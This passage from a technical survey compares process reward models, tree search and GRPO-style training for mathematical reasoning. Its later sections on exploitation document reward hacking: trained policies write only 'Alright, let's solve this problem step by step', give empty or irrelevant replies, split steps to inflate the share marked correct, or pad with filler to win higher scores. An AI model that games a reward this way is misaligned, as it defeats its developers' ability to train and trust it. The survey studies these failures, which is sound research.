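This bonus is larger than Δ once n exceeds

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

n̂ is less than 3 if Δ equals σ, about 8 if Δ is twice σ, and about 91 if Δ is three times σ, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search.

Dalal and colleagues expect search to do harm beyond n̂, but their model does not quite establish this. If the errors are independent and equally large, the right candidate is still more likely to win than any particular wrong one, so choosing the top-scoring candidate beats choosing at random. For search to do worse than a single sample, the scorer must systematically favour some kind of wrong solution. The overly short solutions in Snell's experiments could be an example.

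Their experiment shows how much the scorer matters. Three policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 5,975 questions in ten subjects using beam search with widths from 1 to 4. The two scorers were a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data and perplexity, which here measures how predictable the text is under the policy that generated it.

| Policy | Width 1, PRM (%) | Width 4, PRM (%) | Width 1, perplexity (%) | Width 4, perplexity (%) |
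|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 75.1 | 71.3 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 | 65.4 | 59.7 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 51.2 | 42.4 | 38.5 |

The same search helped every policy when it used the PRM but hurt two of them when it used perplexity. At a width of 4, each selection compares up to 16 candidates, too few to find the point at which the PRM would stop helping. A small gap between the top two scores gives some warning that a selection may be unreliable. In one biology test with perplexity, the gap was below 0.1 in 44% of selections, and in one case a wrong path beat a right one by 0.009.

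### Tree search

Unlike beam search, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which helped the program AlphaGo play Go, can return to a step it has dropped. It keeps a tree whose root is the problem and whose branches are alternative next steps. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes its four stages. Selection follows promising branches down from the root, expansion adds a new step, and simulation estimates how that step will turn out. Backpropagation then updates the records of every branch on the path.

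A common selection rule, UCT, takes the branch with the highest value of

Q + c √( ln(N + 1) / n ),

where Q is the branch's average result so far, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c sets how much to explore. (A tiny constant added to n prevents division by zero.) Suppose c = 0.5 and the parent has had 11 visits. A branch with Q = 0.8 and 10 visits gets about 1.05, while a branch with Q = 0.6 and 1 visit gets about 1.39. The program therefore tries the second branch again, even though its record is worse.

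A PRM can supply the estimate in the simulation stage. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) explains that process scores let the search evaluate unfinished solutions, whereas outcome-based methods give intermediate steps little reward. Another survey, *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), concludes that the search's success often depends on how faithfully the scores reflect the quality of intermediate steps.

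The DeepSeek team tried using MCTS in training but abandoned it. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, they had the policy mark its reasoning steps with tags, then searched for answers using a value model to guide the search. They trained both models on the results and repeated the process. Because there were far more possible continuations than in chess, the team limited how far each node could extend, but this could trap the search in a poor region. The value model, which guided every step, was also hard to train, so the policy did not keep improving.

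The team's report concerns repeated training and gives no figures, and they caution that it does not prove the approach unworkable. They accept that MCTS can help a policy after training if a good value model already exists. They found PRMs useful for ranking solutions and guiding search, but not worth the overhead in large-scale reinforcement learning.

*DeepSearch* (2025) puts MCTS inside reinforcement learning. It addresses the problem of how far a node should extend by giving each node 256 tokens, so a solution of 16,384 tokens has about 64 nodes. In its tests, longer nodes left the tree with fewer branches and made correct solutions harder to find. However, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues observe that training with tree search can still bring only modest gains over training on independently sampled solutions.

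They blame the visit counts. In one of their trees, the search had visited one branch eight times. A second branch made the same substitution in different words, and a third took a different approach. Standard MCTS treated the second and third as equally unexplored. In a simplified model where every inferior strategy has m equivalent wordings, separate counts lead the search to make about m times as many visits to inferior strategies in the long run. Their method adds a small network that uses the policy's internal activity to estimate how familiar a step is, so that similar steps share a count.

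With the policy held fixed, the new counts raised average accuracy on five competition sets from 29.0% to 32.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 63.8% to 66.5% for Qwen3-4B. These are small models, so the result does not show that the method would have worked for DeepSeek. It also does not show that step scores work, because on new problems the search gives a finished solution +1 if it has the most common answer and −1 otherwise, then passes these results back up the tree. This avoids the hard-to-train value model but relies on the majority answer.

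### Search with reasoning models

Much of the evidence above comes from models that write short solutions. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write long ones and often check or revise their own work, which leaves less for an external search to correct. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) tested beam search on several of them. The accuracy of R1 and QwQ-32B dropped sharply at beam sizes above 2, and GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B gained nothing from wider beams. The experiment varied the beam size, so we can't tell from it whether a better scorer would have changed the result.

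PRISM, a method from 2026, uses step judgements to improve a population of solutions. Its main test used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as both the policy and, with a different prompt, the PRM. The PRM marked each step as correct, neutral or incorrect and gave a verdict on the final answer. A fixed formula turned these marks into a score s between 0 and 1.

PRISM starts with ten solutions and runs five rounds. If a few solutions have most of the total weight, the program copies them and drops weak ones, but it limits how many copies of one solution can survive. The policy then rewrites each solution using the comments on its steps, and about one time in ten it tries a different approach instead. If the new version scores s′, the program accepts it with probability

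min(1, (s′/s)^1.25).

A rewrite that lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.6 still has about a 60% chance of acceptance, which helps keep the population varied. At the end, the program adds up the scores for each answer, as in weighted best-of-N.

The table compares PRISM with two methods that use no PRM. In Recursive Self-Aggregation, the model repeatedly combines several solutions into a new one, and in the results shown, a majority vote at the end decides the answer. HMMT is a mathematics competition like AIME. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and the test used 120 of them.

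| Method | AIME 2025 (%) | HMMT 2025 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Estimated total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 58.9 | 44.4 | 59.7 | $0.08 |
| Majority vote of ten | 76.7 | 58.9 | 65.8 | $0.87 |
| Score-weighted vote of the same ten | 77.8 | 59.7 | 64.7 | $1.01 |
| Recursive Self-Aggregation | 87.8 | 77.8 | 68.6 | $4.03 |
| PRISM | 90.0 | 75.4 | 71.4 | $6.76 |

PRISM is much more accurate than majority voting, but using step scores to choose among the original ten solutions barely helped. Most of the improvement came after rewriting began, and Recursive Self-Aggregation achieved a similar improvement without step scores. PRISM beat it on two of the three sets by less than 3 points, roughly one problem on a 30-problem AIME. Two other results suggest more strongly that the step scores helped direct the rewriting. On GPQA, PRISM's rewrites had a higher ratio of wrong answers corrected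 to right answers spoiled than those of most other methods. PRISM also outperformed other methods when few of the original ten solutions were right.

Even this is only partly evidence for step scores, because PRISM's formula depends mostly on the verdict on the final answer. A solution scores at most 0.3 if its answer is judged wrong and at least 0.5 if it is judged right. Accepting more rewrites was only weakly correlated with a better population (0.15 on AIME, 0.17 on GPQA and 0.02 on HMMT).

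### The cost of scoring

Comparing a PRM with majority voting at equal N favours the PRM, because the comparison ignores the computation needed to score solutions. A conventional PRM reads each solution in one pass, but reading a token takes roughly as much arithmetic as writing one with a model of the same size. A PRM as large as the policy therefore about doubles the arithmetic per solution, and the same computation could be used for a majority vote over 2N solutions. With a PRM of 70 billion parameters and a policy of 7 billion, scoring one solution takes about as much computation as writing ten more. The budgets in Snell and colleagues include only what the policy writes, not the computation used for scoring.

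Scorers that write an analysis first need even more compute, and beam search has to wait for scores after every step. In Dalal and colleagues' experiments, a single run on one subject with a beam width of 4 took about a week on one A100, a data-centre chip. PRISM used nearly eight times as much compute as a majority vote over ten solutions. The same compute could have produced almost 80 solutions per problem for the vote, but the published comparison used only ten.

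How much a scorer can help also depends on how often majority voting fails when at least one of the sampled solutions is right. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an accuracy on AIME 2024 of 79.8% for a single solution and 86.7% for majority voting. At least one of 64 solutions was right for 90.0% of the problems, so a perfect scorer choosing among those 64 would have beaten majority voting by only about 3 points.

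## Step scores as a training reward

Step scores can also serve as a reward in training. Outcome rewards take less work to produce, so step scores are worth using only if they help the policy learn faster or learn something it can't learn from final answers.

### How GRPO assigns credit

Many reasoning models learn by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward a partial solution will earn. GRPO saves that cost by comparing solutions with each other. The policy writes a group of G solutions to one problem, solution j earns the reward rⱼ, and its advantage is

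Âⱼ = (rⱼ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to the shopping problem and two of them end in 28. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

Training then adjusts the probability of every token in the group. For each token it tries to maximise

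min( wÂⱼ, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âⱼ ) − βD,

averaged over the tokens in each solution and then over the group. Here w is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the solution. The clip function keeps w between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token in a right solution earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%, which prevents very large updates. D measures how far the policy has drifted from a fixed reference model, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

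The advantage Âⱼ is the same for every token in a solution. If an incorrect solution contains the correct line 4 × 3 = 12 and the wrong line 2 × 5 = 12, GRPO penalizes both lines equally. It can still learn which line caused the error, but this takes many samples. The correct line also appears in correct solutions, where GRPO rewards it, so its rewards and penalties largely cancel, while the wrong line is mostly penalized.

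*VeriGate* (2026), which adds step-level supervision to GRPO, points out a second limitation. When all the solutions in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, this happens in about 92% of groups of eight. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes advantages larger when the deviation is small, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. A single right solution among eight gets an advantage of +2.65, while each of four right solutions among eight gets +1.

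### Adding up step scores or taking the minimum

Step scores can replace the single reward. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the process-supervised version of GRPO normalises the step rewards and gives each token the sum of those that follow it. If r̃ᵢ is the normalised reward of step i in a solution with n steps, each token in step i has the advantage

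r̃ᵢ + r̃ᵢ₊₁ + … + r̃ₙ.

Reinforcement learning normally adds up future rewards, which suits robotics and games because the goal there is usually to maximize total reward. Summing works poorly for reasoning, because a proof with twenty good steps is no better than one with five. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute much of the trouble with using PRMs in training to the sum. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum of the future rewards instead.

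Four invented solutions to the shopping problem show the difference. In this example, the PRM gives positive scores to good steps and to harmless filler such as "Let us work through this carefully", and negative scores to bad steps.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct steps | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| One mistake, then a wrong total | 0.8, −0.9, −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
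| The same after four lines of filler | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, −0.9, −0.2 | 3.3 | −0.9 |
| Four lines of filler and no answer | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

Summing the step scores lets padding lift the wrong solution above the correct one. Subtracting the group's average step score, as GRPO does, corrects their order, but the all-filler solution still ranks first. Taking the minimum makes padding useless, since no number of good lines can make up for a bad one. But the minimum has a weakness in the last row, where the policy avoids a bad step by never attempting the problem.

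In PURE, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and the steps after it get zero. The code does this by reweighting the scores before the usual addition:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(−rₖ/T).

When the temperature T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the effect with a real nine-step solution that has three steps of planning followed by six of flawed calculation. Summing gave the planning steps advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 and gave every calculation step a negative advantage, so the policy would have learned to plan and never calculate. The minimum version (with T = 1 for the illustration) gave all nine steps negative advantages, with the most negative at the first wrong step.

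Both runs that summed the step scores collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 their average over five sets of mathematics problems was about 30%, below the 39.5% of the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on the minimum score instead brought the same model to 49.3% without using any correct answers, compared with 48.3% for answer checking alone. On MATH-500, the minimum-score method matched the accuracy of answer checking in about 30% as many training steps. Combining the PRM with answer checks on a tenth of the problems gave an average of 53.3%.

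That last figure overstates the benefit, because most of the lead comes from AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems. Without AMC, all three trained versions average between 45% and 46%. For the two other base models, however, the combination stays about 3 points ahead of answer checking without AMC. The published scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run, and every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually led to reward hacking.

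### Progress under a separate prover

PURE rewards correct steps, using a PRM trained on PRM800K. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the wrong reward if the goal is more right answers, because a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach one. They instead reward progress, the change a step makes in the probability of reaching the right answer. At the time, training with automatically labeled PRMs had improved on outcome rewards by only 1 to 2%.

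They call the model that finishes the solution the prover, written μ, and keep it separate from the policy π. The effective reward of step i is

Vᵢ(π) + α [Vᵢ(μ) − Vᵢ₋₁(μ)],

where the first term is the policy's own chance of success after the step, the second is the prover's progress, and α sets the balance. Using the policy as its own prover would add nothing. The two terms would then rank the possible next steps identically, and Setlur and colleagues show that the update would be the same as with outcome rewards alone.

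Each step gets credit only for its own progress. If the algorithm also added the progress of all later steps, the sum would reduce to the outcome reward minus the prover's value before the step.

A prover that is too weak or too strong shows little progress at any step, because it fails or succeeds wherever it starts. Suppose that a mistake lowers the policy's chance of success from 0.30 to 0.10. A prover that gets K attempts and succeeds if any of them is right has a chance of 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, where p is the policy's own chance. With K = 4, the mistake lowers the prover's chance from 0.76 to 0.34, a drop of 0.42 compared with the policy's 0.20, which makes the mistake much easier to detect. With K = 32, the chance falls only from almost 1 to 0.97. The prover must also roughly agree with the policy about which steps are good, or the two parts of the reward will favor different steps. The paper's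 theorem combines both requirements, guaranteeing an improvement that grows with how much the prover's progress varies across the policy's possible steps and how well that progress matches the policy's own.

Running a prover after every step would be slow, so Setlur and colleagues trained a process advantage verifier (PAV) to predict the prover's progress. They trained Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. With PAV rewards, both models became more than 7 points more accurate than with outcome rewards alone, and they matched the accuracy from outcome rewards in about a sixth of the training iterations. The best prover for both was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. The larger model therefore improved with help from a weaker one, which would have been unlikely through imitation.

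PAVs probably help because they encourage exploration. Outcome rewards make every step in a failed solution less likely, including the promising ones, whereas PAVs can reward a good first step even if the policy gets the rest wrong. When the 2-billion-parameter models got 64 or more attempts per problem, the PAV-trained model solved the most problems, and the outcome-trained model solved fewer than an earlier version trained only to imitate written solutions.

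This is the strongest result in favour of step rewards in training, but the sixfold figure counts only iterations of the policy and leaves out the many sampled completions needed to train the PAV. Both models are small by current standards. The final answers improved, but the reasoning did not necessarily become sounder.

### Conditional Reward Modeling

Another design ties the step rewards to the outcome by probability theory. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) propose Conditional Reward Modeling, which asks when a solution first enters a "wrong state", one from which it can no longer reach the right answer. Let hᵢ be the probability that this happens at step i, given that it has not happened before. The probability of getting through all n steps safely is

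S = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ),

and the reward for step i is

rᵢ = log(1 − hᵢ).

The rewards add up to log S, so the sum now has a meaning: the log-probability that the whole solution succeeds. It also removes the benefit of padding, because no reward can be above zero. If the model puts h at 0.02 for the pens, 0.90 for 2 × 5 = 12 and 0.05 for the final subtraction, the rewards are −0.02, −2.30 and −0.05, and S is about 0.09. Four lines of filler with h = 0.01 would cost the policy about 0.04 in total. (An empty solution would cost it nothing, so the formula does not rule out the trick in the last row of the earlier table.)

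The reward model learns from the Math-Shepherd data. Training raises S for solutions with right answers. For solutions with wrong answers, it lowers S and raises the probability that the first wrong state occurs at the labelled step. By definition, a solution with a right answer never enters a wrong state, so solutions that contain miracle steps or cancelling errors but end in the right answer count as flawless.

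Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on six sets of problems.

| Reward | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | Average of six sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | 71.6 | 10.0 | 36.9 |
| PURE | 76.0 | 26.6 | 42.2 |
| Conditional Reward Modeling | 77.8 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
| PURE with answer checks | 82.4 | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| Conditional Reward Modeling with answer checks | 80.4 | 33.3 | 49.7 |

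Conditional Reward Modeling did best on average, and almost as well without answer checks as with them. Much of its lead over PURE comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Conditional Reward Modeling solved 13 of those problems without answer checks and 10 with them, a difference that is probably noise. Starting from the same base model, Cheng and colleagues reported 81.8% on MATH-500 for PURE without answer checks, which is higher than either method's score without checks in the table. The two papers used different training problems, so neither shows which method is better.

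### Is outcome supervision statistically harder?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions, labelling every step of a solution has only a modest advantage over labelling the final outcome, even when that means twenty labels instead of one. They measure the advantage by how many labelled solutions a learner needs, whatever algorithm it uses afterwards.

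The learner has n solutions of H steps, each labelled only with its total reward. It looks for a step-reward function whose totals match the labels as closely as possible, by least squares. Let J(π) be the true expected reward of a policy π and Ĵ(π) its expected reward according to the learned function. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every policy,

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √( C log(|R|/δ) / n ),

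where |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration and C measures how well the data cover the steps that π takes. The learner can then fill in the missing step rewards and run any algorithm that needs them.

The proof relies on different solutions passing through the same intermediate state. If many beginnings lead to a state and many endings follow it, comparing the totals shows how much the beginnings and the endings each contribute. An error in the learned rewards can't cancel out along every path, though it might along one.

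The theorem assumes that the data are fixed in advance, that the true step-reward function is among the candidates, and that the label is the sum of the step rewards. The coverage condition is the hardest to meet with language models. C is the largest ratio, over all states and steps, of how often π takes that step in that state to how often the policy that produced the data does. For a language model, the state is all the text so far, so two solutions rarely share a state, and covering the last step means covering the whole solution. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they apply their result to a related training method. If a new policy makes each of 20 steps twice as likely as the old one, the ratio at the last step is 2²⁰, or about a million, and the guarantee is useless in practice.

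Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, find that when the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, learning from outcome labels instead of step labels takes exactly H times as many solutions, apart from logarithmic terms, where H is the number of steps. For solutions of 20 steps, that could mean 20 times as many solutions. But if the outcome is 1 only when every step succeeds, a learner may need on the order of 2ᴴ solutions, even with good coverage. As with a combination lock, a nearly correct attempt doesn't reveal which parts are right. Soundness has this all-or-nothing form, since one invalid step makes the whole solution unsound.

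The theorem also does not cover policies that gather their own data during training, as in GRPO. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for that setting that learns efficiently from outcomes under suitable coverage conditions. It also constructs a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed with outcome rewards, relative to step rewards, grows exponentially with the number of features in the reward. These are worst-case results, whereas a pretrained language model already solves many problems some of the time.

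The theorem is consistent with the sixfold gain from PAVs, since it allows differences of that size and larger. It also compares outcomes with accurate step rewards, while a real PRM makes mistakes. A second result in the same paper supports rewarding progress rather than value. A policy that maximises total progress also maximises the true reward, whichever prover measures it, but one that maximises the sum of values can fall short by a third of the achievable reward. A language model can collect a high value on every line by restating the question, without making any progress. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded values from a strong prover, the resulting policies only rephrased the question.

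### Why many developers use answer checks

*DeepSeek-R1* lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be too poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates the process. The report gives no measurements for any of these, but other work supports the last two. ProcessBench exposed the weakness of Monte Carlo labels, and Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in every run that used the PRM alone.

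The difficulty goes beyond learned scores. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen models of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on puzzles whose correct steps are known. In one set, the model must work out the price of a dish from a chain of statements about other prices, or answer "Unknown" if a link is missing, as it is in half the puzzles. GRPO with outcome rewards taught all three models to always answer "Unknown", which is right half the time.

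They then tried many kinds of process reward. They split the text into steps by sentence, by line or by explicit tags, and rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately or together. The scores came from a judge model, from the policy's uncertainty, or from rules that compared intermediate values with the known ones. None of these rewards gave a useful training signal for any model on either of two puzzle sets. The failure of the rule-based rewards is the most informative, because a poor PRM cannot explain it. But the paper gives no figures for these attempts, and larger models might have done better.

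Putting one correct worked solution into every GRPO group raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's solve rate on the price puzzles to 99.3%. Starting with easier puzzles instead raised it to 97.1%. Both methods give the model successful solutions to learn from, which step rewards had not led it to find.

Answer checking remained common in 2026. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, an August survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), reports that for mathematics and code, a program usually compares the output with a known answer or runs tests. It also describes GRPO as widely used. The survey covers the field as a whole, so it does not show which rewards each leading open model uses. For tasks without exact answers, it describes training with learned reward models, written marking criteria and judge models, and warns that their scores are only proxies for the intended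 goal.

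## How policies exploit step scores

A PRM that scores ordinary solutions well can still be a poor reward. Training keeps moving the policy towards whatever text scores highest, including text unlike anything in the PRM's training data. A standard formula shows how strong this pull is. Suppose training maximises the score R minus β times the drift from the original model π_ref. The best possible policy then writes response y to problem x with a probability proportional to

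π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β).

Suppose the original model writes an empty reply once in 10,000 attempts, and the PRM gives this reply 1.0 and every other reply 0.6. With β = 0.05, the share of empty replies rises to about 23%. With β = 0.02, almost all replies are empty.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to single steps and argues that overrating a bad step does more harm than underrating a good one. PRMs tend to overrate bad steps. On PRMBench, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM approved 69% of the wrong steps and rejected only 4% of the correct ones. The paper attributes this partly to training data in which most steps are correct. Retraining the PRM to rank a correct step above a wrong one at the same point in a solution cut the share of wrong steps it approved to 47% and raised the share of correct steps it rejected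 to 13%.

The retrained PRM worked better as a training reward than the original, but still fell short of plain answer checking. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 31.2% of GSM8K problems after training with the original PRM as its only reward, and 42.5% with the retrained PRM. *VeriGate*, from the same group, reports the same 31.2% for the original PRM and 71.1% for plain answer checking.

### Editing finished solutions

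Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, first tested PRMs without any training. They took solutions from ProcessBench, had GPT-4o edit them in eight ways, and measured how much each edit changed the score. Four of the edits leave the reasoning intact, so they should not change a good PRM's score. The other four break the reasoning or its connection to the question.

Both PRMs had 7 billion parameters. Qwen's PRM checks steps for errors, so the team scored each solution by its lowest step score. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success, so the team used the last step score instead.

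| Edit | Mean change, Qwen PRM | Mean change, Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make them wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make them terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

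Rewording barely changes the scores, as it should. The last row is more worrying, because removing the question lowered Qwen's scores by only 0.07 on average, even though nobody could know without the shopping problem whether the pens cost 3 or Ana bought 4 of them. Low starting scores probably don't explain the small drop. Scores run from 0 to 1, and they fell by an average of 0.85 in another test, so the solutions there must have averaged at least 0.85 to begin with.

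Some of this tolerance is reasonable, since a solution often reveals what the question was and anyone can still check that 4 × 3 = 12. The Qwen PRM also lowered its scores sharply when the numbers in the question contradicted the solution. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that PRMs detect fluent writing and do not verify reasoning. That conclusion fits the Skywork PRM better than the Qwen PRM, for which it is too strong, because Qwen took off 0.85 for wrong numbers and 0.78 for an unfounded assumption. The results for the unrelated question are hard to interpret. According to the paper's discussion, Skywork penalised the mismatch heavily and Qwen mostly missed it, but the average scores fell more for Qwen.

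The team also found that text chosen to raise scores could make a small Skywork PRM rate flawed solutions highly, but it worked poorly or not at all on the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs.

### Training on step scores alone

Next, Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, with a PRM's score as the only reward. They ran this once with the Qwen PRM and once with a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, and tracked how many final answers were right.

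With the Skywork PRM, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The policy wrote elaborate solutions that were wrong. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step".

To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, the team reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems while keeping the mathematics the same. Better reasoning should keep its score after rewording. The original policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average, the trained policy's scored 0.641, and the reworded ones scored 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was therefore

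(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%.

The remaining 57% survived rewording, but it can hardly reflect better reasoning, because almost every answer was wrong. It may come from features that rewording doesn't change, such as the number of steps or the amount of calculation. The 43% is also uncertain, because the rewording may have left some of the favoured style in place or damaged some of the mathematics. Rewording the original policy's solutions as well would have been a useful control. The earlier edits are somewhat reassuring because rewording lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only 0.02, though those scores came from a larger Skywork PRM.

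These experiments were a severe test because the policy could solve at most one AIME problem in 30. With so few correct solutions to learn from, it may have been able to raise its reward only by exploiting the PRM. A stronger policy, or one trained on easier problems, would have more correct solutions to learn from. The reward included no answer checks, and the PRMs came from only two families.

Other work suggests that exploitation does occur but can start later in training. Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PURE, and it improved substantially before reward hacking began at training step 270. At that point, the PRM's reward jumped and the share of right answers fell sharply.

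### Empty steps and confident style

The two policies exploited their PRMs differently, and what each PRM measures probably explains much of the difference.

The Qwen PRM scores correctness, so it is accurate when it gives a high score to an opening sentence that makes no mathematical claim and therefore contains no mistake. Every real step adds a chance of error. If a policy gets each step right 90% of the time, a five-step solution is free of errors only 59% of the time, while the empty opening is always free of them. A reward set by the worst step therefore favours attempting nothing, as with the all-filler solution to the shopping problem. Even a flawless PRM for correctness would encourage this, because the reward doesn't require the policy to finish the problem.

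Cheng and colleagues saw an extreme version, in which policies replied "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. They point out that a conventional PRM scores each step without information about what follows, so it cannot lower a step's score when the solution stops there.

The Skywork PRM estimates the chance of success, so a policy gains much less from an empty opening. A weak policy that has only said it will solve an AIME problem is still likely to fail. A flawless PRM of this kind would be hard to exploit through its last score, because the chance of success is either 1 or 0 once a solution has stated its answer. But to score it correctly, the PRM would have to work out whether the answer is right, which a model with 1.5 billion parameters can rarely do for AIME problems. It has to rely on features that correlated with success in its training data, which may include an orderly layout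 and a confident tone, and a policy can learn to produce those without solving the problem.

Requiring a finished answer would rule out the empty opening but not a confident wrong solution. Catching that takes a better PRM or an independent check of the answer.

However, the type of score only roughly corresponds to the type of exploitation, and the two PRMs also differed in size and training. In *VeriGate*, a policy trained on the product of the Qwen PRM's step scores wrote long solutions instead of empty ones. Its high-scoring wrong answers tended to have more words and steps than its low-scoring ones, and they overused certain stylistic words. A PRM that gives high scores to most wrong steps can be exploited in both ways.

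Policies can also exploit the way a reward counts steps. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tried a reward that depended partly on the fraction of steps marked correct. A solution with four good steps and one bad one has a fraction of 0.8, but splitting the four good steps into 19 raises it to 0.95. The policy did this, and its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39 between training steps 80 and 270. Under another formula, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy put the whole solution into a single step.

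The problem extends beyond mathematics. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions about a passage, giving each sentence of reasoning +1 if the passage supported it and −1 otherwise. The models learned to add sentences that the passage supported but that contributed nothing to the answer, so the team penalized redundant sentences. They also applied the sentence rewards only when the final answer was right.

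### Using the PRM only when every answer fails

*VeriGate* (May 2026) takes almost the opposite approach and uses step scores only when all the sampled answers are wrong. For each problem, the policy writes eight solutions and a program checks the answers. If some are right and some wrong, training proceeds as in ordinary GRPO. If all are wrong, the answer checks give GRPO no training signal, so *VeriGate* uses the PRM's step scores instead.

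The PRM's scores then produce a separate advantage for each step. Like the process-supervised version of GRPO, the method adds each step's score to all later ones, but it normalises after adding, by subtracting the mean of the sums over all steps in the group and dividing by their standard deviation. A writing habit that raises or scales all the sums for a problem equally therefore gives no advantage. This protection is limited because an exploit usually starts in one or two of the eight solutions and gives those an advantage over the rest. The method also sums step scores, which PURE stopped doing because it rewards padding.

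The table shows average accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on six sets of problems after training on MATH. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that corrects some of its biases.

| Training signal | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer checks, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Answer checks, Dr. GRPO | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores, always on | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, only when all answers fail | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step advantages, always on | 21.7 |
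| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Restricting when the PRM applies matters far more than how its scores are combined. It raises accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7% even with the crude product of scores. The gain over answer checks alone is modest, at 3.0 points over GRPO and 1.2 over Dr. GRPO. The paper's headline gain of about 20% is the average of the relative improvements on each set, including 84% on AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. AMC also accounts for about two-thirds of the 3.0 points. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, average accuracy rose from 42.0% to 43.6%.

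At that size, the product of step scores did little damage even when it was always on, and the policy reached 40.9%. The larger policy may have been more robust, but the team also trained it with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model fixed. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

The PRM may have most of the influence on hard problems, although the name suggests that it plays a minor part. Before training, the smaller policy got every answer wrong on 45.6% of MATH problems and on 82.9% of a harder set, DAPO-MATH. One epoch of GRPO, a single pass through the training problems, reduced these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%. The rule therefore uses the PRM more often on DAPO-MATH, where the PRM's scores matched the correctness of the answers much less well than on MATH-500.

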